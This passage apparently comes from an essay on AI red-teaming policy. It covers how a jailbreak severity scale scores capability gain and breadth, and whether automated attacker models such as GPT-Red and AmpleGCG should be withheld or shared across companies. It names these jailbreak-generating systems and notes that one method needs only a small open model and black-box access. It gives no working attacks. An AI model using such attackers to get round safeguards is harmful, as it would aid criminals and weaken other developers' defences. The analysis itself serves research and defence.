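A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0, however easy it is to use. For example, a jailbreak that helped a model find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Reviewers can raise a score, for instance if there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

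Anthropic also calls breadth "universality", by which it means the range of hacking tasks, not the number of language models the jailbreak works on. None of the four ratings directly measures whether a jailbreak also works on other companies' models. That makes sense for a company deciding what to repair in its own product, but a jailbreak that works on many companies' models is more serious for the industry as a whole, so a common standard might need a fifth rating.

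### Deciding who can use the attacker

An attacker model that is good enough to help developers can also help criminals. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because it considers the model too dangerous to release. Liao and Sun also planned at first to withhold AmpleGCG's generator.

The case for secrecy is strongest for shared attackers. An attacker that works on only one model is of little use to criminals once the developer has repaired or replaced that model. A shared attacker could keep working on other companies' products, including those whose developers have never had a chance to train against it. But those developers would also benefit most from its attacks. OpenAI could share selected attacks with them without releasing the attacker, although Active Attacks suggests that the attacks would need to be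 varied to help much.

Secrecy also protects less if others can build something similar. Yin and colleagues released their code, and their method needs only a small, freely available model and black-box access to the targets.
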